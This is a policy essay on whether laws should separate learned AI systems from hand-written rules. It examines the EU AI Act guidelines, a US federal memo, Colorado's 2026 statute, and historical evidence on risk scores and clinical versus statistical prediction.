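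Narayanan questions whether making officials name a target helps. He cites a 1959 paper in which Charles Lindblom argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract, and instead discover them by choosing between actual policies. An agency that has to name a target first may adopt the one favoured by the most persistent party, or leave the choice to engineers, who pick whatever is easiest to model. The target would then be subject to the same political influence that Johnson and Zhang find in the categories.

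A better ranking also doesn't create more housing. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) caution against assuming that efficiency from such tools means doing more with less. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to predict who needs help most.

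The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and Zhang has since co-written Liu and colleagues' paper with her critics. Wang and colleagues object that agencies adopt predictive tools without showing that they work, and Johnson and Zhang make much the same complaint about categories. A duty to test any rule that allocates scarce help would answer both objections. Lighter duties on learned systems would also remove the bias towards categories, but they would leave both kinds of rule untested.

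### Limited controllability

Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, find the Act's main criterion, whether a system infers how to generate outputs, too vague for real cases. They use borderline examples such as COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, to show that fairly simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes. Excluding such software could let developers escape the law, especially when a rule-based system includes results from statistics or machine learning. They would still treat AI systems as a separate category, but propose "limited controllability" as a more workable sign that a system belongs in it.

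A regulator could measure how well developers can predict and control a program's results. It could, for example, draw 200 past cases and ask the developers to predict each result before running the program. It could then ask them to change one kind of result and count how many other results also changed. The three-factor housing sheet would pass easily, and a large language model would probably do badly. A hand-written benefits program with thousands of conditions that programmers have patched for twenty years might also do badly, and a good test should catch it.

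But the score would depend on who made the predictions, since the engineer who wrote the code will do better than the caseworker who uses it. Any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers would have to run the test just to learn whether the law applied to them.

Regulators can at least grade how a system was built. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) sorts systems into levels from 0 to 4. At level 0, people set the entire rule. At level 1, only the rule's weights are learned from data, as in the housing sheet. At level 2, data are also used to select from options that people listed in advance. At level 3, the structure of the rule is learned from data. At level 4, which includes large language models, the features that the rule uses also depend on the data.

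Poretschkin and Naeven then made two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. For the first, an algorithm chose the factors and the cut-off points, such as the one between low and middle incomes. For the second, people chose both, and a regression set only the weights. The first was graded level 3 and the second level 1. Yet given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, each scorecard ranked the defaulter as the worse risk about 85% of the time. The grade reflected how much the data had shaped each scorecard, but was little guide to how well it worked.

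Controllability is also an unreliable guide to harm. A rule that stops benefits for anyone who misses one appointment is fully controllable, but it could leave thousands of people without money. Systems that are harder to control are more likely to cause unintended harm, but a law that tested only for controllability would exempt rules like this one, whose harm officials could easily have foreseen.

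### Defining scope by the sources of risk

Schuett would drop the term "AI" from the scope of these laws and name the sources of risk instead. A source may be a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and may exploit loopholes in how its developers defined them. It may also be an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as being able to buy things. An assistant with that capability needs more regulation than one that only gives birthday reminders. Schuett checks each kind of definition against six requirements.

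| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids catching harmless systems | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids missing harmful systems | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible as technology changes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Because none of the three is good enough alone, he recommends combining them. His example is a law covering facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and are used for law enforcement. Each added condition excludes more harmless systems, but it can't bring in harmful ones the law would otherwise miss, because a system has to meet every condition. This law would not cover a police force's hand-written face-matching program.

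Schuett's approach is not fully technique-neutral, because he thinks a recruiting system using a simple statistical method would pose different risks from one using supervised learning. But logistic regression is both a simple statistical method and a form of supervised learning, since it learns from labelled cases. Lawmakers would have to decide which side of his distinction such methods fall on before a regulator could apply it.

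Applications are easier to check than techniques, because an inspector can usually find out whether a police force uses facial recognition. But lawmakers must first decide which applications are dangerous, and that is harder. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes how France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK scored risk by very different methods under the same food-safety rules. Their results differed, even though food inspectors have far more experience with contaminated food than anyone has with most AI applications.

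Some of this difficulty may come from looking for one definition for every purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2022) suggests that policymakers can often write a definition to suit the application. Tomic and Stimac (2025) instead look for features that will last as technology changes, and organise their framework around decision models, data and interface design. A hand-written program also processes data and has an interface, so at least part of the framework would apply to it too.

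### How wide the law would become

The worry about burdening ordinary software is greatest for a law with no technical limit. Center for Data Innovation's *EU Finally Moving Forward With Machine Learning Act* (2023) gives washing machines and Spotify's recommendations as examples of the mostly harmless AI that a broad definition covers. Despite its title, Grady's *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023) calls for a definition that covers only approaches that create significant challenges, and complains that the broad version penalizes technologies with no "novel risks". Novelty may matter if existing law already deals with the older risks. But novelty doesn't measure harm, and a family that wrongly loses its benefits is no less harmed because the fault is an old one.

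Renda and Engler reply that the high-risk list already keeps the law narrow. The Commission's original proposal listed techniques in an annex, which the Commission could update without amending the Act, a process that might take years. The proposal imposed requirements only on high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated were less than 10% of the total.

That estimate was for AI systems, and a law covering all consequential software would draw from a much larger pool of programs. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems, 800 of them high-risk, and 100,000 other programs. If only 1% of the other programs have high-risk uses, the number of systems subject to heavy duties rises from 800 to 1,800. Whether that is too many depends on what the extra 1,000 programs do.

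That makes the list of uses crucial. Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, criticizes both the Act's broad definition and its closed risk categories. Renda and Engler also concede that a badly drawn list could catch trivial applications.

The law firm Linklaters suggests that the definition of AI may not matter much in practice, because the technology needed for the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. A technique-neutral law would then make little difference. But credit scoring is one of those uses, and lenders often use logistic regression for it. Poretschkin and Naeven find that the Commission's guidelines can support either answer on whether logistic regression counts as AI, so for uses like this the definition can determine whether any of the high-risk duties apply.

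Many of those duties would make sense for hand-written software. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides the Act's main high-risk articles into 87 requirements and finds that only 27 (31%) directly address risks specific to AI. Most of the rest concern organisation and documentation, and an agency could apply them to hand-written rules, though at some expense.

Renda and Engler would reduce that expense by letting the EU's AI Office and the regulators for each sector decide which techniques and applications count as high-risk in a given context. A housing regulator could then exempt simple points tables but not neural networks, or exempt neither if the tables were used to decide who lost their home.

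## Can a statute separate learned systems from written rules?

Both sides of the argument mostly assume that officials could tell learned systems from hand-written rules if a law required it. Lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. The EU's definition of AI covers some programs whose rules people wrote and leaves out some whose rules came from data. A US federal memo comes closer to simply separating the two. Colorado abandoned the distinction in May 2026 but kept part of it in an exclusion for spreadsheets.

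### What the EU definition requires

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that runs with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. All software runs on machines and produces outputs. The Act makes adaptiveness optional by using the word "may". Autonomy means some independence from human involvement, and a program that produces its output by itself has enough of it, even if someone must type in the data. An ordinary tax calculator seems to meet all of these conditions.

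The definition therefore depends mostly on inference. Recital 12, which explains the definition in the Act's preamble, describes inference partly as the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". It names two groups of techniques that make this possible: machine learning, which learns from data how to reach an objective, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital also excludes systems that run on rules defined only by people.

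In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to how a system is built. A model that learned its weights last year can therefore count as AI even if it now only applies a fixed formula. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition of AI means. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically.

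### Hand-written rules that count as AI

Paragraph 39 of the guidelines covers expert systems, including early software for medical diagnosis. People wrote the rules for these systems, but the European Commission still counts them as AI because they draw conclusions from those rules by logical inference.

The difference between an expert system and an ordinary program can be slight. Suppose a council's lawyers write two rules for its housing list. A household with a child under five counts as a young family, and a young family with an income below £1,500 a month gets priority. A programmer could write these as two if-then statements that run in order. Another could store them in a list and add an inference engine, a general program that finds a rule matching the known facts, applies it, and repeats until nothing new follows. For a couple with a baby and an income of £1,400 a month, the engine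 first infers that they are a young family and then that they have priority. The if-then version gives the same answer for every household. Yet paragraph 46 excludes programs that follow fixed human-programmed rules without "logic-based inference", so the if-then version is probably outside the Act, while the version with the engine could be inside it.

An engine might not add risk even when a program has thousands of rules. Rules that different experts wrote at different times can combine in ways none of them expected, but so can thousands of if-then statements, and a programmer may find those interactions just as hard to spot.

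The guidelines are also inconsistent about where this category ends. Paragraph 39 includes search methods, but paragraph 48 excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves with minimax, which picks the best move assuming the opponent will also play well. Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", although paragraph 39 gives medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI. The developer of a hand-written diagnostic program could cite the guidelines to argue either that it is AI or that it isn't.

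### Learned models that don't count

Paragraphs 41 to 51 describe systems that may be able to infer "in a narrow manner" but still fall outside the definition. Some of them learn from data. The European Commission's examples include the following:

| System | Where its rule comes from | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled e-mails | Data | AI |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | People | AI |
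| Chess program that uses minimax | People | Not AI |
| Database search for last month's customers | People | Not AI |
| Learned approximation of cloud physics in a weather model | Data | Not AI |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | Data | Not AI |

Both the covered and the excluded systems include learned and hand-written ones. The covered systems seem to share sophistication instead. In its summary, the Commission describes AI systems as able to handle complex relationships and patterns, and it explains the exclusions by a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust outputs. Sophistication is different from learning and has its own problems as a guide to risk.

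Under paragraph 42, one sign that a system does only basic data processing is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". Long use can be relevant to risk because it gives people time to learn how a method tends to fail. But this experience is with the method rather than with any particular model. If a welfare office fitted a regression to its own claims last month, nobody knows yet how that regression will fail.

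Paragraph 49 excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The examples are mostly harmless, such as predicting that a share price will equal its historical average. Read literally, though, the test could exclude a complicated model because it works badly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and an agency trains a neural network to find them. The network flags 25 of the fraudulent claims and 25 honest ones, and misses the other 25 frauds, so it gets 950 claims right. A program that labels every claim honest also gets 950 right. If performance means accuracy, this basic rule matches the network, and the network falls outside the Act even though it puts 25 honest people under suspicion and the rule puts nobody under suspicion. The Commission can hardly have intended this, but it gives no measure of performance that would rule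 it out.

### The dispute over logistic regression

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This could mean that logistic regression itself is outside the Act. It could also mean that only software for doing such calculations faster is outside, in which case the Act could still cover a regression that decides who gets a benefit. Poretschkin and Naeven found that the guidelines can support either reading. The sentence is hard to take at face value because logistic regression is a model, and the optimisation method is what a computer uses to find the model's weights.

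The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that the Act covers a regression fitted to benefit claims. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responds to the February 2025 version of the Commission's guidelines. It relies on paragraph 45, which distinguishes optimising how a system runs from adjusting its "decision making models". An office that fits such a regression is adjusting the model that makes the decision, so on ICCL's reading the exclusion doesn't apply.

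ICCL also points out that under recital 12 a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer but still calls them basic, which ICCL considers a contradiction. ICCL describes the reference to long use as "bizarre".

*The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, 2026) applies the definition to SPIDeRR, a tool not yet in use that estimates from an online questionnaire how likely someone is to have a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the questions for their clinical relevance, and a logistic regression then set the weights for symptoms such as joint pain and morning stiffness. The weights are now fixed, and a person could in principle do the calculation by hand.

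SPIDeRR clearly runs on a machine, has an objective, produces outputs and can influence its surroundings, but so does a rule-based spell checker. It doesn't adapt, but the definition doesn't require it to. Autonomy and inference are harder to judge, because SPIDeRR showed both while the computer was estimating the weights but shows little or no sign of either in use. Villalobos-Quesada finds no clear instructions for weighing one phase against the other and reaches no firm conclusion. The tool also doesn't match any of the Commission's examples of excluded systems, and Villalobos-Quesada doubts that the Commission meant paragraph 42 to exclude regression itself.

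The guidelines may settle more of this question than the case study suggests. Under paragraph 18, a program is autonomous enough if it takes typed answers and produces a result by itself, as SPIDeRR does. Under paragraph 29, the test for inference covers the building phase, when SPIDeRR's weights were derived from data. SPIDeRR would then be an AI system unless paragraph 42 excludes it, and the narrower reading of that paragraph seems better. Still, a small hospital might not want to rely on that argument for compliance.

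Villalobos-Quesada worries that developers will respond by treating every simple statistical tool as AI, and cites a Dutch non-governmental organisation that advises them to "err on the side of caution". The paper suggests that future research could consider whether a system's risk, transparency or explainability, none of which is part of the current definition, should help decide if the Act applies to it.

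The dispute has become less urgent for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Lenders that score applicants with logistic regression therefore have longer to find out whether those duties apply to them. The definition and the Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

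### The US federal definition

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget also known as M-25-21, governs how US federal agencies use AI themselves. Its definition of AI comes much closer to separating learned systems from hand-written rules. It excludes any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating exactly what they observed someone do, and robotic process automation, which is software for routine office steps such as copying data between forms.

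The memo doesn't exempt any system for being simple, whether because it has few parameters, uses a basic type of model or learned from little data. If a federal agency adopted the housing score sheets from the earlier example, the memo would cover the statistician's sheet but not the committee's, although they have the same factors and points. Among the EU's borderline cases, logistic regression is clearly AI under the memo, while a traditional expert system seems to be outside it because people define all its rules.

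This makes Vought's definition easier to apply than the EU's, but not necessarily a better way to identify dangerous systems. The memo deals with danger separately, through a category called high-impact AI. This covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, health or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and, when appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human. The criteria for high impact don't concern technique, but the duties apply only to AI, so an agency that replaced a regression with hand-written cut-offs could drop them all while making the same decisions about the same people.

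The memo deals sensibly with systems that combine learned and written parts. It covers functions that implement AI or rely on it, but not an entire information system just because some of it is AI. In the earlier benefits example, the rule that suspends payments relies on a model's fraud score, so the memo would cover the rule's threshold as well as the model. But a learned spelling corrector wouldn't bring the rest of a benefits program under the memo.

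### Predictive and evidence-based tools in health software

US health regulators tried a similar split for software that advises clinicians. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. A January 2024 rule revised ONC's requirements for "decision support interventions", which can be predictive or evidence-based (ONC, 2024). Broadly, a predictive tool uses relationships that a model learned from training data, for example to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis. An evidence-based tool applies a rule that people drew from research or clinical guidelines, such as one that warns when two drugs interact.

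From January 2025, developers whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool and manage its risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer would maintain it. The item about training data applies only to learned tools, but a doctor might equally want to know how well a hand-written warning performs.

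In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements along with 34 of the 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), came out in October 2026 and cuts only 14 criteria (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). It still ends the disclosures, often called AI model cards (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). It also ends the risk-management duty, according to Nonalgorithmic. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

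According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of evidence that the disclosures helped in clinical practice and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Neither reason depends on how dangerous predictive tools are compared with evidence-based ones. The proposal also kept both categories but removed much of what had made the distinction matter.

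### Colorado's "uses computation"

In May 2026 Colorado replaced a law on artificial intelligence with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which regulates "automated decision-making technology". The bill defines this as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", if someone uses the output to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Output includes predictions, scores, rankings and classifications. The definition applies whether the system's rules were learned from data or written by hand.

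The Act limits its scope by how the technology is used. It applies when the output has more than a trivial influence on a decision and affects the result, and when the decision concerns education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people that they use such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, although the organisation must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

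Developers must also describe the kinds of data they used for training, as far as they know them. The developer of a hand-written rule would have no training data to describe but would still have to disclose the other information, such as the rule's known limits and risks. The Colorado legislature could therefore include a duty specific to learned systems without exempting hand-written rules from the other duties.

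If the housing association operated in Colorado, put its two score sheets into software and refused tenancies to people with high scores, it would have the same duties for both sheets. If it used the scores only to offer early advice, as in the original example, the Act probably wouldn't apply to either.

The Colorado General Assembly excluded spreadsheets that "require human analysis and do not use machine learning" or large AI models. If the association kept its sheets as spreadsheets and an officer studied the totals before each decision, the committee's version would be exempt. The statistician's might not be, depending on whether a spreadsheet "uses" machine learning when someone has typed a fitted weight into one of its cells. The Act doesn't define machine learning, so a court might have to decide. A spreadsheet that rejects applicants automatically isn't exempt, whoever set its points.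 The human analysis condition has some connection with risk, because an officer may catch a mistake. The machine learning condition could exempt one spreadsheet but not another that contains the same numbers.

The Act also excludes calculators and databases without defining either. The maker of benefits software might try calling it an eligibility calculator, although its effects would go well beyond arithmetic.

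A larger gap is that the Act's definition of a consequential decision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", with identity checks and monitoring among the examples. The Act can therefore apply to a program that stops a family's benefits after miscalculating its income, but may exempt one that stops the same benefits after wrongly flagging the family for fraud. The exclusion ends with a reference to controls that state or federal law requires, and it isn't clear whether this limits the whole exclusion or only some of the examples. Vought's memo, by contrast, presumes that AI used to detect fraud in federal services is high-impact. But the memo covers only learned systems, so a hand-written fraud rule could fall outside both the Act and the memo.

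The law also exempts medical devices under federal oversight and most decisions by health-care organisations subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA. Insurers can comply by following separate state rules. These exemptions apply whatever technique a system uses. Colorado has largely avoided disputes over the definition of learning, but its officials now have to argue about which systems qualify as fraud prevention or calculators.

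### A learned rule in four lines

CORELS, an algorithm that produces very short rules from data, is a good test of these definitions. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) used it to predict who would reoffend within two years. The resulting rule list predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no reoffending for everybody else. Angelino and colleagues found such lists about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool mentioned earlier, on data from Broward County, Florida.

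A committee could easily have written this list, but CORELS found it by searching through an enormous number of possible lists. It gives each one a score that combines errors with length:

score = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule, and lower scores are better. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, which gives a score of 0.36. Now suppose two other rules misclassify 35% of people by themselves. Any list that begins with those two rules scores at least 0.37, because later rules apply only to people the first two didn't cover and can't correct their mistakes. CORELS can therefore discard all of these lists without examining each one. It continues until it has examined or ruled out every list it could build from the conditions it started with, which proves that no other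 such list scores better on the training data.

The rule list counts as AI under the federal memo, which considers no system too simple to qualify, and an agency that used it to assess suspects would have to treat it as high-impact. The EU definition probably covers it too, because machine learning derived the list from data. A regulator who thought it too basic could try to exclude it under paragraph 49, but then COMPAS could arguably be excluded as well, because a basic rule would have matched its performance.

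Colorado's definition includes the list once it runs in software, but the Act doesn't cover criminal justice. A landlord who used the list to reject tenants would have duties to them, while a court that used it to set bail would not, even though that decision can keep someone in jail. The Act omits this use however the developer made the rule.

A legislator might read the list, like it and propose it as the state's bail policy, and the legislature might pass it after a long debate. The rule would have come from data, but elected representatives would have debated it line by line, which would answer one of the main objections to learned rules. The debate might also change the list. Angelino and colleagues warn that these models can't be used for policy-making as they stand, because they don't show what causes reoffending or account for the consequences of right and wrong predictions.

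### A program written to imitate people

The reverse case occurred at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a hand-written program behaved much like a trained model. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wanted to reduce the work of the staff who screened applications and make their choices more consistent, so he studied how they decided and wrote a program to do the same. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, he kept modifying it until, in 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

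The program discriminated, as the panel had. It guessed applicants' race from their surnames and places of birth. It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and deducted an average of three for being a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. *A Blot on the Profession* estimates that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

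It is hard to tell whether this was a learned system. A training procedure also adjusts a program until it agrees with past decisions, but here a person seems to have made the adjustments. If Franglen chose the 15 points himself, the program ran on rules that people alone had defined, so the federal memo would exclude it and the EU definition probably would too. But according to IEEE Spectrum, he assured colleagues that the rules about names and birthplaces came from data on earlier admissions, and the Eticas Foundation describes the program as "trained" on past screenings. If a statistical procedure did set the 15 points, the memo would cover the program and the EU definition might. A regulator would have had to find out how Franglen arrived at the number, even though the effect on the applicants who lost the points was the same either way.

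Because the rules were explicit, anyone who read them could have seen the problem. Several people did, but the school kept using the program. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and found nothing wrong. William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

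Collier, a lecturer at the school, discovered the bias by chance in November 1986, when he walked past Evans's office and saw the program running. He asked Evans to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and higher scores were worse, so only the man would have got an interview. The 18-point difference matches the two penalties added together. Collier's test didn't require him to read any code, and it would have worked just as well on a learned model with the same two inputs, provided he had access to it.

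Automation also made the discrimination easier to prove, because it left investigators a list of penalties that schools relying on human screeners did not have. *A Blot on the Profession* stresses that the program added no bias beyond the panel's own, and notes that St George's admitted more students with non-European names than most London medical schools, 12% against 5% at Westminster.

Colorado's Act would cover a program like this however its author chose the points, because the program influences decisions about education. Rejected applicants could ask what types of personal data the school had used, and the school would have to list surname and place of birth. In fact, Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. The commission was enforcing the Race Relations Act, so it didn't need to establish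 whether the program had learned anything.

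## What a century of risk scores shows about accuracy and bias

There would be good reason to regulate learned systems differently if fitting a rule to data made it err more often, or against different people. For about a hundred years, researchers have studied whether it does, mostly using short scores that predict crime, illness or success at university. The earliest scores come from prisons, where parole boards had to judge which prisoners would break the conditions of their release.

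### Burgess's parole table

In 1923 Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates on facts that seemed to predict success (Schuessler 1955, *Parole Prediction*). Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, put the idea into practice in 1928. He sorted the records of 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons by 21 factors, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. On each factor, a man earned one point if he belonged to a category whose members broke parole less often than average, so all factors counted equally (unit weights). Burgess then calculated what share of the men at each score had broken parole, in a table covering 1,000 men.

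| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The table improves predictions about individuals less than these percentages suggest. About 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so a board that expected every man to succeed would be wrong 285 times. A board using the table would expect failure only from the 110 men with 6 points or fewer, since those were the only scores at which most men failed. It would be right about 76 of them and wrong about 34, and it would miss the other 209 violators. That makes 243 mistakes, or 15% fewer. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Duncan calculated this reduction for 22 published tables and found an average of 16%. The ranking could still help a board choose whom to release first, since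 only about 2% of the men with 14 or more points broke parole.

It isn't clear whether a modern statute would treat Burgess's score as learned. Schuessler says violation rates in the data determined which categories earned a point. Grove and Meehl (1996) write in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that expert opinion determined this. The heading of Burgess's table refers to factors "above the average", which fits Schuessler's version better. If Schuessler is right, the data determined the direction of each factor and Burgess set the weights.

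Critics objected almost immediately that some factors predict failure much better than others and should count for more. George Vold tested this on 1,192 Minnesota cases in 1931. He scored everyone with and without weights, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92, so they ranked people in nearly the same order. In 1954 Bernard Kirby used regression to choose and weight the factors for 455 federal parolees. His table was slightly better than a comparable one with arbitrary weights, and about 10% better than making the same prediction for everybody.

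### Scores against professional judgment

Three prison psychiatrists had also predicted how Burgess's parolees would do. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided. Psychologists call a professional's unaided judgment "clinical" prediction and any fixed procedure for combining facts "mechanical" or "statistical" prediction, whether the procedure's weights came from data or from a person.

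Two studies from the 1940s show how broad the second category is. Theodore Sarbin predicted college students' grades from only a test score and their school grades, using an equation with weights fitted to data. Counsellors had the same information plus several more tests and an interview with each student, but they did no better than the equation for women and worse for men. Phyllis Wittman predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. She used a 30-item scale and set the weights by judgment after reading earlier research, so it was essentially a hand-written rule. Across all the patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff.

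The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The mechanical method did at least as well in nearly all of them, and the one study he scored for the clinicians turned out to have a statistical error. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 136 studies from psychology, medicine, education and criminal justice. Mechanical prediction was clearly better in 64, about equal in 64 and clearly worse in 8, where "clearly" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians had extra information in most of the studies, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the formulas.

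This is strong evidence for using a rule of some kind, but much weaker evidence about where the rule should come from. Grove and Meehl report that formulas with fitted weights did best and that plain sums "do not seem to work as well". However, the studies used different formulas on different tasks, so some of this gap may reflect the tasks. Grove and Meehl also expected fitted weights to be better, "though not necessarily by very much". A fairer test would apply both kinds of formula to the same people.

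### Equal weights and fitted weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports several tests of this kind. Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, so higher numbers are better.

| Task | People | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
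|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing psychosis from neurosis | 861 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 111 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Fitted weights always look best on the cases used to fit them. On new cases they did worse than equal weights for both groups of students, because they partly reflected coincidences in the original cases. With 861 patients, coincidences mattered much less and the fitted weights were clearly better. Dawes says an organisation needs at least 15 or 20 cases per factor before fitting is worthwhile.

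Equal weights do so well partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose that someone has put all the factors on a common scale and given each the right direction, so that higher values go with more of the outcome. The correlation between their plain sum and the outcome is then

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

where M is the number of factors, r₁ to r_M are their individual correlations with the outcome, and r̄ is the average correlation between one factor and another. Take three factors that are unrelated to each other and have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome. Their sum has a correlation of 0.9/√3, or 0.52. The best possible weights would count the first factor twice as much as the third, but would only raise the correlation to 0.54. If a committee got the direction of the third factor wrong, though, the correlation would fall to 0.29.

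Choosing the right factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction therefore matter far more than weighting them precisely. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan confirmed this by giving factors random weights in the right direction. For the Illinois students, the random formulas had an average correlation of 0.51 with actual grades, and formulas that imitated each human judge's weights reached 0.50. The judges themselves, who knew which facts mattered but combined them inconsistently, reached 0.33.

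Experts may be better than data at the part that matters most. Doctors would hardly have treated asthma as a sign of low risk, as the hospital model described earlier did. Experts can also write a rule when there is no outcome to fit a model to. In the 1970s Denver's officials had to choose a police bullet and couldn't agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the injuries it might cause the attacker and bystanders. Two researchers suggested weighting all three equally and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. The city adopted a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them.

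This evidence suggests that fitting a short score to data makes it more accurate than writing it by hand when there are plenty of records, and less accurate when there are few. An agency can find out whether fitting helped by testing the score on new cases, and the same test would reveal mistakes in a score written by a committee.

### Do complex models do better?

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 bail cases involving nonviolent offences. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, to 64 facts about each defendant and case. They also fitted a logistic regression to just two facts, the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court. They then rounded the regression's weights into points.

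| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

A judge who released without bail everyone scoring 10 or less would release a 28-year-old who had missed court once, but not a 23-year-old with the same record. Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share who missed court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The random forest performed almost identically to the two-factor sheet.

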